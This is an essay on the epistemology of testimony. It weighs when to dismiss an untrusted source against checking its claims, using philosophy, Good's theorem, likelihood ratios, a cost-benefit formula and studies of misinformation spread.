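# Dismissing a source or checking its claims: when each is reasonable

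## Judging the source and judging the claim

People learn most of what they know from others. Few have measured the distance to the sun or read the trials behind their prescriptions; they believed a teacher, a newspaper or a doctor. Philosophers call a statement testimony when the hearer accepts it because the speaker made it, and the source is the person, outlet or institution that makes the statement. Sources make mistakes, and some lie. Nobody has time to check everything, so people develop habits about whom to listen to and whom to ignore. Philosophers, psychologists and courts have long argued about which of those habits are reasonable.

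Suppose the host of a popular health podcast says that a cheap mineral tablet shortens colds. Last winter he recommended a throat spray for colds, and trials then found that it did nothing. A listener who remembers the spray could look up the research on the tablet, or she could decide she has heard enough from him and put on something else. Neither choice is obviously unreasonable.

### What is true, and whom to believe

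In *Informiertes Vertrauen in Wissenschaft* (2022), an article on public trust in science during the COVID-19 pandemic, the psychologist Rainer Bromme separates two questions that a listener might ask. To answer "What is true?", she evaluates the claim first-hand, checking whether it is internally consistent and whether it fits her own experience and whatever else she knows. To answer "Whom can one believe?", she evaluates it second-hand, by judging the people who vouch for it.

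Bromme's example is the worry that mRNA vaccines might affect the genes of vaccinated people in the long run. Scientists agree that they do not, but the vaccines were new, the worry sounded plausible, and many people online encouraged it. Someone without training in the subject cannot settle the question just by thinking about it. She can take the word of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, without understanding what an mRNA vaccine is. Or she can choose sources she trusts and let them explain why the vaccines are safe, which combines the two kinds of evaluation. Bromme warns that once she follows the explanation, it feels like her own judgement, although it rests on immunology she has not learned and she still depends on the people who have.

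The same goes for the tablet. If the listener looks up a trial, she has to trust that the researchers ran it as they describe. For most claims, then, checking means replacing one source with others that have better standing and adding what little she can verify herself.

According to Bromme, people instinctively judge claims for themselves and look at the source mainly when a claim conflicts with what they already think. This works well enough in daily life but badly for claims that take expertise to judge, partly because easy wording can sway readers. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes earlier work in which lay readers saw medical arguments either full of technical terms or in everyday words. Readers of the easy version agreed more, felt surer of their own judgement and were less inclined to consult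 an expert. Other studies found the same effect even when the text came from an obviously untrustworthy source. The 2021 experiment used 43 students in Germany who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Each read four short texts, which were easy or difficult and supported or opposed that belief. Easy wording swayed the students only when the text agreed with them.

That is a small sample on one topic, with nobody from the other side of the question. Still, it fits with *More than true or false*, where readers in two of four experiments tended to judge false claims true when the claims matched their beliefs. A listener who already likes supplements and hears a friendly account of how minerals help the immune system would probably struggle to catch an error by thinking about the content. Remembering the throat spray may help her more. *Third-hand evaluation of science-related information*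 (2025) proposes, for this sort of reason, adding a kind of evaluation that turns attention to the people receiving the information.

Second-hand evaluation involves several separate judgments. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, had 237 people read an invented science blog post and rate its author on pairs of opposites such as "honest" and "dishonest". The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers labelled expertise, integrity and benevolence, and a fresh sample of 345 people showed the same pattern. So the podcast host may be sincere but know little medicine, or he may know a good deal but have a stake in the tablet company. Either is a reason for distrust, but they will lead to different kinds of error, which matters when the listener decides how much weight to give his word.

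### Three responses to a distrusted source

Suppose she does distrust him. She can stop listening, listen but give his word no weight, or discount it, letting it change her opinion of the tablet only a little. The first two are both dismissal, which means giving a source's statements no weight without examining them.

Switching off may be the oldest of these. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) cite experiments in which vervet and rhesus monkeys did not act on alarm calls from an individual that had raised a string of false alarms. They prefer the simpler explanation that the call has become mere noise to the monkeys, rather than that the monkeys understand it and reject it. People can understand a claim and still reject it, as a passer-by does when a drunk in the street reports a white elephant round the corner.

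The difference matters because some statements can be judged without trusting the speaker. Sperber and colleagues mention logical proofs and remarks that are proved true by being made, such as a sentence in French from someone who claims to know a few words of French. If the host lays out an argument whose steps the listener can follow, his bad record does not make the steps invalid, though she will notice this only if she is still listening. But switching off saves her the effort of listening and checking, which is usually why people do it.

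Discounting can also go too far. *Norms of Credibility* (2017) takes up the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of a "credibility deficit", which a speaker suffers when a hearer believes her less than the evidence for her truthfulness supports. Fricker is concerned with deficits that come from prejudice against a social group, but the definition does not require prejudice. A listener who is annoyed about a throat spray makes the same error if she will not take the host's word for when the next episode comes out.

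### Whether a speaker has to earn trust

Whether we need a reason to dismiss a source depends on whether we should trust sources by default, and philosophers have disagreed about that since the eighteenth century. In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume argued that we trust testimony only because experience has shown that witnesses usually tell the truth and that the facts usually match their reports. On this view, a bad enough record removes that trust. A man "noted for falsehood and villainy", Hume wrote, has "no manner of authority with us". He also allowed for trusting testimony less without dismissing it. Parsons's *Hume on Miracles* quotes a passage in which Hume lists grounds for suspicion that "may diminish or destroy" the force of testimony, such as witnesses contradicting one another or having an interest in what they affirm.

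Hume's successors are called reductionists because they try to reduce trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they hold that a hearer may believe a speaker only if she has positive reasons to think the speaker's testimony reliable and no unanswered reason to doubt the statement. Her positive reasons cannot ultimately rest on more testimony. Without such a rule, reductionists argue, people would be entitled to believe any blogger on any subject as long as they knew nothing against him.

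Requiring positive reasons for trust raises the problem of where those reasons come from. If a hearer asks Bill to confirm what Alice says, she then needs Carly to vouch for Bill, and eventually she must return to Alice or find yet another person. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady made this objection in 1992 against reductionists who want proof that testimony in general is reliable. "Local" reductionists require only grounds for trusting this speaker on this occasion. For example, a hearer can believe a friend who says he has a new puppy because he has been right about such things before and she once visited and saw the animal. This reply is sensible, but it does not account for travellers in a strange country, who seem entitled to believe a passer-by's directions, or three-year-olds, who have had no time to check their parents' record.

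Thomas Reid, by contrast, argued in 1764 that humans have a God-given disposition to speak the truth and a matching one to believe what others tell them, and that they are entitled to rely on both. Coady's position belongs to the same family. *The Epistemology of Testimony*, a Metanexus review of his book, describes testimony on his account as a source of knowledge in many respects on a par with perception and memory. On this view, a hearer trusts a speaker until something counts against the speaker. Some defenders also argue that words could never have acquired stable meanings unless people mostly used them to say true things. Critics answer with cases like one from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which someone sees aliens drop a notebook containing a message, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. Nothing counts against the report, yet it would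 be odd to believe it.

A reductionist can decline to believe an unknown podcast host without giving a reason, while a follower of Reid needs one. They nearly agree about the host with the throat spray, since both count a failed recommendation as evidence against him, but neither view settles how strong that evidence is. Both views are also poor guides to how much to discount a report, because they concern when a hearer is justified in *believing* it, and a report that falls well short of justifying belief may still deserve some weight.

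### Monitoring the speaker

Elizabeth Fricker, a different philosopher from Miranda Fricker, takes a position that bears more closely on dismissal. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) calls the presumptive right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". In her view, a hearer must always assess the speaker. The hearer should stay alert throughout the exchange, so that she would notice and respond to any signs of untrustworthiness, but she need not vet the speaker as a security service would. Much of this monitoring can happen unconsciously.

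For Fricker, the hearer assesses only whether the speaker is trustworthy about one particular utterance. The speaker is trustworthy if the utterance is sincere and she is competent about its content, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. The hearer may assume sincerity by default if he is watching for signs of duplicity and sees none. He may assume competence by default only on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names, what they had for breakfast or the familiar objects in front of them. On subjects where people are often wrong, he needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances before he may believe her.

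In the podcast case, Fricker's view allows finer distinctions than either Hume's man of villainy or Reid's natural trust. People are often wrong about whether a mineral shortens colds, so the listener was not entitled to take the host's word for it even before the spray failed. If he says that he took the tablet on Monday, she may believe him unless something in his manner or situation suggests otherwise. Since trustworthiness belongs to single utterances, Fricker allows that a generally untrustworthy person can be trustworthy in one case, and that the hearer can know it. Her view therefore gives little support to dismissing a source wholesale, but it supports withholding belief from many individual statements, which for some sources may amount to much the same thing.

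The main empirical objection is that people are bad at monitoring. In the standard experiment, observers watch short clips of strangers, half of whom are lying, and judge who is lying. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Bond and DePaulo pooled 384 research samples and found accuracy within a few points of that, for professionals and long-term acquaintances as well as for students. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, concludes that monitoring speakers is on a par with trusting them blindly. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, makes a different argument, which would hold even if monitoring worked. If 90 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, someone who inspects each marble will tend to pick red ones, but so will someone in a blindfold. Similarly, most speakers are honest because social norms punish lying, so a hearer who accepts what people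 say will mostly form true beliefs. On this argument, anyone who values monitoring only because it makes beliefs reliable has no use for it.

This evidence is strong against the idea that a listener can tell from the host's voice whether he means what he says. It does much less to show that she should ignore what she knows about him. The clips show strangers with no record to consult, and Herbert accepts that such studies hardly test whether people can spot a conflict between a statement and their other beliefs. The marbles don't settle the matter either, because the listener has already drawn a bad marble from this jar. It is also a jar of honest speakers, and an honest speaker can be quite wrong about colds. The argument leaves Fricker's refusal to presume competence on difficult subjects more or less intact.

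### Checking speaker and content together

The argument so far has been about what hearers ought to do. Sperber and colleagues claim that humans in fact have a set of mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which protect them against the risk that others will misinform them. This vigilance is compatible with all trust except blind trust. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because everyone watches the others a little.

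On this account, people assess both the content of a statement and whether its source is competent and well-meaning. Checking the content takes little extra effort, because a hearer has to call up some of her own beliefs to understand a statement at all, and that is enough to reveal certain conflicts. How she resolves a conflict depends on how sure she is of each side. If she thought Gil was in his early twenties and he tells her that he is 29, she corrects herself. But suppose she believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom she trusts, says that he is only 22. Hardly anyone qualifies by that age, so she must become less confident either in what Lucy says or in her own belief about Gil's job. Judgements of source and claim thus affect each other, and an implausible statement makes its speaker somewhat less credible.

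The evidence for all this is mixed in quality. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had seemed to show the reverse, that people accept whatever they hear and reject it only afterwards. They gave participants invented facts about Hopi vocabulary ("A Monishna is a star"), each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE, and distracted some of them during the signal. The distracted participants tended to remember false statements as true. Later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov found no automatic acceptance when they used statements that would matter to someone if false, such as "Patrick is a good father". Studies of children also suggest that vigilance starts early, since three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate before. But Sperber and colleagues present their account as a framework for further research, and a mechanism that checks new claims against old beliefs will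 carry over any errors in them, as the climate students suggest.

If the framework is roughly right, someone who keeps listening to a source she distrusts can still protect herself by checking the content of its claims, which takes little beyond the time spent listening. She gives up that check if she stops listening. However, the framework has no measure of how far a given report should change her beliefs.

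### The likelihood ratio

Probability theory offers one way to weigh a source's report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Owen, Sobel and Goldman among the philosophers who have used it to explain how a hearer can gain reasons for accepting testimony. The central quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the source would make this report if the claim were true, divided by the chance that it would make the same report if the claim were false.

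Suppose that, before the host speaks, the listener gives the tablet a 20% chance of working. Of 100 remedies like it, 20 would work and 80 would not. A good source might recommend 16 of the 20 that work (80%) and 16 of the 80 that do not (20%). Half of the 32 remedies it recommends work, so its recommendation raises the tablet's chance from 20% to 50%. The calculation is quicker with odds. The source's likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4, and the odds after a report are the odds before it multiplied by that ratio. Here, odds of 1 to 4 become even.

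| Likelihood ratio | Recommends, of 20 that work | Recommends, of 80 that do not | Chance that a recommended remedy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 33% |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 1/4 | 4 | 64 | about 6% |

A host who praises whatever his sponsor makes has a ratio of 1. He would praise the tablet whether or not it worked, so his praise should not change the listener's estimate. Dismissing a source treats its ratio as 1, which is right for the sponsored host but too harsh for a source with a ratio of 2. A listener who discounts the second source instead of dismissing it should raise her estimate to about a third.

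A source that is usually wrong can still have a ratio above 1. Suppose only three in ten of the host's recommended remedies work. If two in ten remedies of this kind work in general, his recommendation raises the chance from 20% to 30%, a ratio of about 1.7. Conversely, on an easy subject, a source that is right 90% of the time has a ratio below 1 if 95% of such claims are true. To interpret a track record, the listener has to know how often claims of that sort are true anyway.

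Dismissal works worst for the source in the bottom row. With a ratio of 1/4, its recommendation lowers the chance that the remedy works from 20% to about 6%, which makes it quite informative as a warning. A listener who gives it no weight stays at 20% and loses that information. Such sources are probably uncommon, because ordinary ignorance produces scattered errors and pushes the ratio towards 1. The ratio falls well below 1 only when something pushes the errors in one direction, as when a host makes a point of backing whatever the trials have rejected. The value of the warning also depends on the question. It helps a good deal if the listener is deciding whether to take a tablet, but much less if the listener wants the best of thirty remedies, since ruling out the host's favourite still leaves twenty-nine.

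## When checking a source's claims costs more than it returns

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem that comes close to showing that a listener who weighs every report correctly has no reason to ignore any source. Even a source that is nearly always wrong can serve as a warning. But the theorem rests on conditions that ordinary listeners often fail to meet, and each failure gives them a reason to stop listening.

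### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse can work out its chances from one fact, that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. Each figure is right for the evidence behind it, so why should she prefer the one that uses more? Good's answer is that if an observation is free, someone who makes it before choosing can expect to do at least as well as someone who chooses straight away. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs this answer and finds versions of it in earlier work by Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage.

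Suppose a course of the mineral tablets costs $4 and would be worth $10 to the podcast listener if the tablets work. She should buy it only if she thinks the chance that they work is above 40%, so at her starting estimate of 20% she doesn't. Now suppose she can first hear, for free, from a source with a likelihood ratio of 4, which recommends 32 in 100 remedies like this one. If it recommends the tablets, her estimate rises to 50% and she pays $4 for something worth $5 on average. If it doesn't, she still doesn't buy them. Hearing the source first is therefore worth 32 cents on average. A recommendation from a source with a ratio of 2 would raise her estimate only to 33%, so she still wouldn't buy the tablets. Hearing that source would be worth nothing to her, though it would do no harm.

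The general proof compares two sums. Let *e* stand for each thing she might observe and P(*e*) for its probability:

- Choosing now: the maximum, over all acts, of Σ P(*e*) × (value of the act given *e*)
- Looking first: Σ P(*e*) × (the maximum, over all acts, of the value of the act given *e*)

Schwarz explains in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that choosing now yields the maximum of an average, while looking first yields the average of the maxima, which is never smaller. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes. A government that can set a different tax regime in each state does at least as well, by its own measure, as it would with one regime for the whole country, because it can always pick the same regime everywhere.

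Good's result can apply even when the source is unreliable. Ahmed and Salow describe a bettor who can hear a free racing tip, and she needs only some opinion about how reliable the tipster is. The tip may still mislead her on the day, because the result concerns what she can expect before she hears it.

### How the conditions fail

Ahmed and Salow take "free" to mean that gathering the evidence requires no money or time and giving up no other opportunity. They note that Good never advised anyone to read everything on a subject before writing about it. If the listener has to sit through forty minutes of podcast to collect her 32 cents, she should do something else. People most often dismiss a source because checking it isn't worth the time, which involves no hostility towards the source.

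Schwarz points out that the proof also assumes she will revise her beliefs correctly after looking and then make the best choice. Suppose she treats a source with a ratio of 2 as if its ratio were 4, perhaps because the host explains things so clearly. She buys whenever he recommends something, which is 48 times in 100, and each time she pays $4 for something worth $3.33. On average she loses 32 cents per remedy, as much as the better source would have earned her, so she is better off not listening if she cannot correct for her enthusiasm.

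She can also be wrong about how the host picked his evidence. Suppose twenty teams have tested the tablet, one trial came out well by luck, and he accurately describes only that one. A listener who knows how he chooses his trials will barely change her estimate that the tablet works, because he would have found something to praise either way. One who takes the trial at face value will raise her estimate a good deal. Ahmed and Salow credit the economist John Geanakoplos with showing in 1989 that Good's theorem can fail for people who take evidence at face value, as it can for people who are forgetful or think wishfully. Finding out how someone selects his evidence usually takes far more work than hearing it.

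Finally, looking must not change what is at stake. In Schwarz's example, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography would rather have the novel, but if she first reads a summary that names the villain, she will have spoiled it and will take the biography. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes more generally that extra information can lower expected utility once actions alter the probabilities of the states that matter. This rarely comes up for most listeners and most podcasts, but it does when a source depends on attention, because listening then has consequences of its own.

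### The break-even point

A rough formula shows how these costs combine. Let *q* be the share of a source's claims that are true, new to the listener and useful, and treat all the rest as false. Each useful claim is worth *v* to her. Checking any claim costs *c*. The check always passes a useful claim, but it also passes a false one with probability *f*, and believing a false claim costs her *L*. On average, then, checking one claim returns

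*qv* − (1 − *q*)*fL* − *c*

The useful claims bring in *qv*, the false claims that slip through take away (1 − *q*)*fL*, and she pays *c* every time. Collecting the terms in *q* shows that checking pays when

*q* > (*c* + *fL*) / (*v* + *fL*)

Say a check takes 5 minutes of her time, a useful claim is worth 30 minutes, one false claim in ten gets past her, and believing one wastes 20 minutes. Then *fL* is 2 and the threshold is 7/32, or about 22%. With a source at 30%, a hundred checks gain her 900 minutes from useful claims, lose 140 to false ones and take 500, so she comes out 260 minutes ahead. With a source at 15%, she ends up 220 minutes behind.

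These numbers are invented, and the threshold moves a lot when they change:

| Change to the starting values | Threshold for *q* |
|---|---|
| None (*c* = 5, *v* = 30, *f* = 0.1, *L* = 20) | 22% |
| Half the useful claims would have reached her anyway (*v* = 15) | 41% |
| A check takes one minute (*c* = 1) | 9% |
| Half of false claims get past her (*f* = 0.5) | 38% |
| Believing a false claim costs ten times as much (*L* = 200) | 50% |

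People who defend listening to everyone tend to forget the second row. If a cheap tablet did shorten colds, the listener would probably hear about it from her pharmacist or a newspaper before long. The host deserves credit only for telling her things she would otherwise have missed, or for telling her weeks earlier. If only one reporter covers a town council, though, nobody else will supply what that reporter leaves out. An accurate source can also score badly, because *q* counts only claims that are new and useful. Someone who repeats yesterday's headlines without error has a *q* near zero.

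Treating the remaining claims as false is a little unfair to such a source, since claims that are true but stale waste time without doing damage. If all the remaining claims were of this kind, the threshold would be *c*/*v*, about 17%. For most sources it will lie between the two figures.

When checks are free (*c* = 0), the threshold falls only to about 6%, and below that level checking still loses her something. Of a hundred claims from a source at 5%, 5 useful ones pass her check and so do 9 or 10 false ones, so she loses more than she gains if she believes every claim that passes. This doesn't contradict Good, because his ideal listener would notice that most of the claims that passed were false and would not act on a pass alone. The formula describes someone who makes the common mistake of believing whatever survives her check.

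Even a source that clears the threshold may not be worth checking, because the time could go to a better one. Each check of a source at 60% would yield a net gain worth about 12 minutes, compared with less than 3 for the source at 30%. If she has half an hour and the better source has not run out of claims, she should give it the whole half hour. People often ignore a mediocre outlet because they have something better to read, without having judged whether the outlet is worth reading in itself.

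She also has to estimate *q*. Suppose she checks ten claims from a new source and drops it if fewer than three are useful. If the true share of useful claims is 40%, she will wrongly drop the source about one time in six. If it is 15%, she will wrongly keep it about as often. The test takes fifty minutes per source, which helps explain why people rely on other people's opinions of a source.

### Differences between sources and within them

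A single *q* for each source is useful only if it describes most of what the source puts out. Suppose two health newsletters make twenty claims each, and 60% of the claims are useful in one and 5% in the other. By dropping the worse newsletter, the listener misses one useful claim and saves herself twenty checks. If the same claims were rearranged so that each newsletter had a medical column at 60% and a diet column at 5%, both newsletters would average about 33%. That is above the threshold, so she would keep both if she judged each newsletter as a whole. With the invented numbers above, she would lose 108 minutes on the diet columns, which is over 40% of what she gains from the medical columns. To avoid that loss, she would have to judge each column separately.

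Filtering by source works when sources differ greatly in quality and each is consistent, but it hardly helps when quality varies mostly within each source.

Researchers who study the news face the same choice, and they mostly filter by source. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) describes rating individual articles as preferable, but starts from ratings of whole websites because tens of thousands of articles are too many to rate by hand. It draws on an earlier comparison of six sets of expert ratings, which largely agreed about which sites were better. That agreement is good evidence that sites differ in average quality, but it doesn't show how much the articles on any one site differ.

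A source's claims may differ a lot in accuracy, sometimes on purpose. Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, modelled a game in which an outlet chooses whether to publish a true or a false story and readers choose whether to engage with it. They asked what an outlet should do if it gains only when people engage with its false stories. Publishing only false stories works poorly, because readers who want the truth stop engaging. The successful outlets in their simulations published more false stories when engagement rose and returned to true ones when it fell, to win readers back. Fairly inattentive readers ended up engaging more with the false stories than with the true ones, although they preferred the truth.

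The same researchers then took 1,000 headlines from 20 misinformation sites and 20 mainstream ones, collected 20,000 ratings of how accurate the headlines seemed, and compared the ratings with Facebook engagement. Headlines that seemed less accurate drew more engagement on the misinformation sites and less on the mainstream ones. Raters also judged many headlines from the misinformation sites more accurate than many mainstream ones. The raters were members of the public judging how headlines looked, so their ratings don't establish which stories were true. But if outlets do behave as in the model, a track record can mislead. A reader who samples an outlet while it is trying to win her trust will set *q* too high, because it will fall once she becomes a regular reader.

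Articles from the same reliable outlet vary too. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) studied articles from reliable sources that the same social media users shared alongside misinformation. These articles were significantly more likely than others from the same outlets to contain narratives found in the misinformation. They can still be true, and filtering by source lets all of them through.

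Such articles may do more damage than outright fabrications. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, covers research on Facebook links about COVID-19 vaccines. Fact-checkers had flagged some of the links as misinformation. Others, many from credible mainstream outlets, implied that vaccines were harmful but were not flagged. One of these reported the rare case of a healthy young person who died after vaccination. Flagged links discouraged vaccination more among the people who saw them, but far fewer people saw them. Per Facebook user, the unflagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 percentage points and the flagged ones by 0.05. Someone who had blocked every disreputable site would have avoided only the smaller effect.

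### How concentrated false news is

The best evidence in favour of filtering by source is that a few sites and accounts produce or pass on most false news. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched American voter records to 16,442 active Twitter accounts. They traced the political links these people shared, and those posted by the accounts they followed, between August and early December 2016. Fake news sites accounted for 5% of the political links the panel could have seen. About sixteen people, 0.1% of the panel, accounted for 79.8% of the sharing of fake news, and 1% of the panel accounted for 80% of the exposure to it. Seven sites supplied more than half of all exposures to fake news.

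Later studies also found misinformation concentrated in a few accounts. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024), by Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, studied a much larger panel of 664,391 registered voters during the 2020 election. Of these, 2,107 people, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the links to fake news sites, and 5.2% of the panel followed at least one of them. In *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025), Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues studied a smaller platform around its public opening in early 2024. Low-credibility links were rare there, at 0.08% of posts, and ten accounts posted 62% of them. The site ratings used in the study covered only about a sixth of the posts with links, so they may have missed some bad sites. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026)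 ranks accounts by how much misinformation they are likely to spread, and finds that a few influential users whose own posts regularly go viral hold most of the top places.

Ignoring the few accounts that share most fake news helps an individual reader less than the headline figures suggest. In 2020 these heavy sharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower, so unfollowing them would have left the rest. In 2016, ordinary panel members who saw at least two fake news links nearly always got them from more than one site, and over half got them from five or more. A platform benefits more from this concentration than a reader does. In a simulation by Grinberg and colleagues, limiting each account to 20 political links a day cut content from fake news sites by 32% and affected 1% of what everyone else posted.

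Using these studies to defend source-level filtering is also somewhat circular. Both Twitter studies counted a link as fake news because of the site that published it, whatever the story, so they cannot show how consistent the sites were. The 2016 data give some indication, though. Grinberg and colleagues sorted the sites into classes, and those that published almost nothing but fabrications accounted for only 0.7% of political exposures. Sites with known or suspected flaws in their editorial process accounted for 4.3%, and included all of the top seven. Most of the fake news that people came across was from outlets that were unreliable in a more ordinary way, and a reader who ignored them would have missed some true stories.

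The accounts were mixed as well. The average heavy sharer in 2020 posted about 16 political links a day, fewer than 3 of them to fake news sites. At face value, that is a fairly high *q*, perhaps well above the threshold. But about three quarters of these people's tweets were retweets, so a follower could have found much of the good material elsewhere. Ignoring these accounts is reasonable mainly because followers would lose little true information.

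### Critical ignoring

In *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens* (2022), Anastasia Kozyreva, Sam Wineburg, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ralph Hertwig argue that people should learn to ignore information deliberately, and that schools should teach pupils what to ignore as well as how to think about what they read. They use "critical ignoring" to mean filtering and blocking information to control what reaches you and to see less that is false or poor. They class it as a form of deliberate ignorance, which means choosing not to know something even when finding out would take almost no effort.

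The apparent conflict between critical ignoring and Good's proof that a rational person never needs to ignore information is mostly superficial, because the four researchers are writing about people for whom Good's conditions fail. In a later essay, *‘Critical Ignoring’ May Be Just as Vital as Critical Thinking*, Hertwig, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) give two reasons why careful evaluation is not enough online. First, there is so much material that anyone who tried to evaluate it all would never get round to reading the good material they had identified. Second, thinking hard about a worthless page gives its makers the attention they wanted.

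They recommend three strategies. One is *self-nudging*, in which people rearrange their surroundings to avoid temptation, for example by turning off notifications, setting time limits or deleting an app. This makes sense for someone who does not trust her own later choices, whereas Good's proof assumes those choices will be sound. Nieman Lab's *What’s the best way to deal with a flood of misinformation?* (2022) quotes the paper's account of an experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who paid people to deactivate Facebook for a month. The participants gained about an hour a day for life offline, felt slightly better and became a little less polarised in their political views, but they also knew somewhat less about political news. Many people would accept that exchange for an extra hour a day, though the lost knowledge still counts against it.

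*Lateral reading* means leaving an unfamiliar page to see what others say about its source. It replaces a separate check on every claim with one check on the source, which takes little effort when the source is consistent.

The third strategy, *do not feed the trolls*, is to refuse to answer people who post to provoke or harass. Trolls want attention, so a reply encourages them. Hertwig and colleagues add that science denialists use similar tactics to make it look as if there is a debate where there is none, and a serious rebuttal can help them do it. Listening or replying here affects more than the listener's own beliefs, as reading the summary did for the crime novel. The formula can include this harm as an extra term *a* for every claim she attends to, true or false, so that the threshold becomes (*c* + *a* + *fL*)/(*v* + *fL*). If each act of attention does 3 minutes' worth of harm, the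 threshold in the example rises from 22% to 31%. Most of that harm falls on other people, so a listener who considers only herself will leave it out.

The size of *a* depends on what she does. A public argument under a troll's post shows it to more people, whereas reading the post and closing the tab adds little more than one view. The advice is therefore much stronger against replying than against reading. In *When Should we Argue?*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2026) begins by endorsing the advice about trolls, because arguments with strangers often harden positions and may undermine what onlookers know. But he adds that engaging may work better than it seems to, since political partisans do appear to respond to arguments, by amounts so small that the person arguing rarely sees them. Hertwig and colleagues themselves treat ignoring trolls as a first line of defence, alongside blocking, reporting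 and moderation by the platforms. They say this moderation should include debunking.

Ignoring sources well also takes knowledge. The four researchers admit that people must recognise the signs of an untrustworthy source to know what to ignore, and the people who most need this skill are the least likely to have it. Someone who trusts unreliable outlets will apply all three strategies to reliable ones, muting the public health agency, reading what her favourite podcasters say about it, and refusing to argue with its defenders.

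A listener who ignores a source also stops updating her opinion of it. If the host with the throat spray hires a pharmacist to vet his recommendations, *q* may double, and the listener who left last winter won't know. She can limit this error with little effort by sampling an episode now and then, or by noticing when people she trusts begin to quote him.

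## Sources used for testimony and sources used for ideas

If someone who still occasionally listens to the podcast host's show wants to know whether the tablet works, his recommendation is testimony, and his record with the throat spray counts heavily against it. She might instead be listening for ideas, such as a guess about how minerals act on a virus or a reason to doubt the last trial she read about. He has to supply an argument for those, and if she can check it herself, his record matters much less.

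### When an argument replaces its author

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) uses an example to show why a source's authority matters less once its argument can be checked. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Each makes a surprising claim about rocks without supporting it, and Arthur reasonably thinks Barry's claim 90% likely and Charles's 10% likely. Both then give equally good, full technical arguments, with references that check out. If Arthur can follow the technical part, he should now believe them almost equally.

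Knowing a speaker's credentials doesn't make the quality of the argument irrelevant. If David gives a careful explanation of a claim in physics and Ernie gives one full of leaps of faith, Arthur will believe David. He should still find David more believable after learning that both are physicists, or that both are clowns.

Yudkowsky explains this with the example of a slippery pavement. A sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise it to 90%, and the fact that it is night no longer affects their estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In probability terms, the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

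He draws a similar chain for experts. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come across those arguments and form their beliefs. A hearer who knows only what the expert believes can infer that good arguments probably exist, and from there that the claim is probably true. A hearer who already has the arguments doesn't need the expert's opinion:

P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

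When the essay appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias, a commenter objected that Yudkowsky had asserted the asymmetry without showing it, and that rearranging his words could "prove" that authority screens off evidence. The commenter has a point, since the equation follows from the chain, which is an assumption. The chain holds only if the expert's belief depends on the truth solely through the argument that the hearer has seen, and experts usually know things that they leave out. Yudkowsky concedes that a good authority is more likely to have heard of any counterevidence, and that judging one step of an argument may take intuitions that need thirty years to build. He would believe the physicist E. T. Jaynes slightly more readily than himself if both said the same thing about probability, though he also mentions having found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books.

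### What a partial check leaves out

The economist Robin Hanson commented under the essay that people in only a few technical fields give complete arguments to audiences able to judge them, and that the arguments people give are often a small part of what convinced them.

More often, a listener can follow the logic but check only some of the premises, and she has to take the rest on trust. Suppose the host's argument for the tablet is valid and rests on five facts, of which she confirms two. If he gets facts like these right 95% of the time, and his errors are independent, the probability that the other three are all true is 86%. If he gets them right 70% of the time, it is 34%. So even after she has checked the logic and two of the facts, how much she should believe the argument depends heavily on how reliable he is.

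Omissions are harder to deal with, because there is no claim to check. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a case in which the same reported coin flips make it 89% or 6% likely that a coin is biased towards heads, depending on how the listener thinks the reporter chose which flips to mention. To see how this can happen, suppose a coin lands on one side twice as often as the other, nobody knows which side, and the reporter mentions three heads. If there were only three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If there were ten flips and the reporter left out seven tails, the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. A listener who checks every reported flip will find nothing false. To catch the omission, she has to go beyond checking the argument and look for evidence the reporter did not mention.

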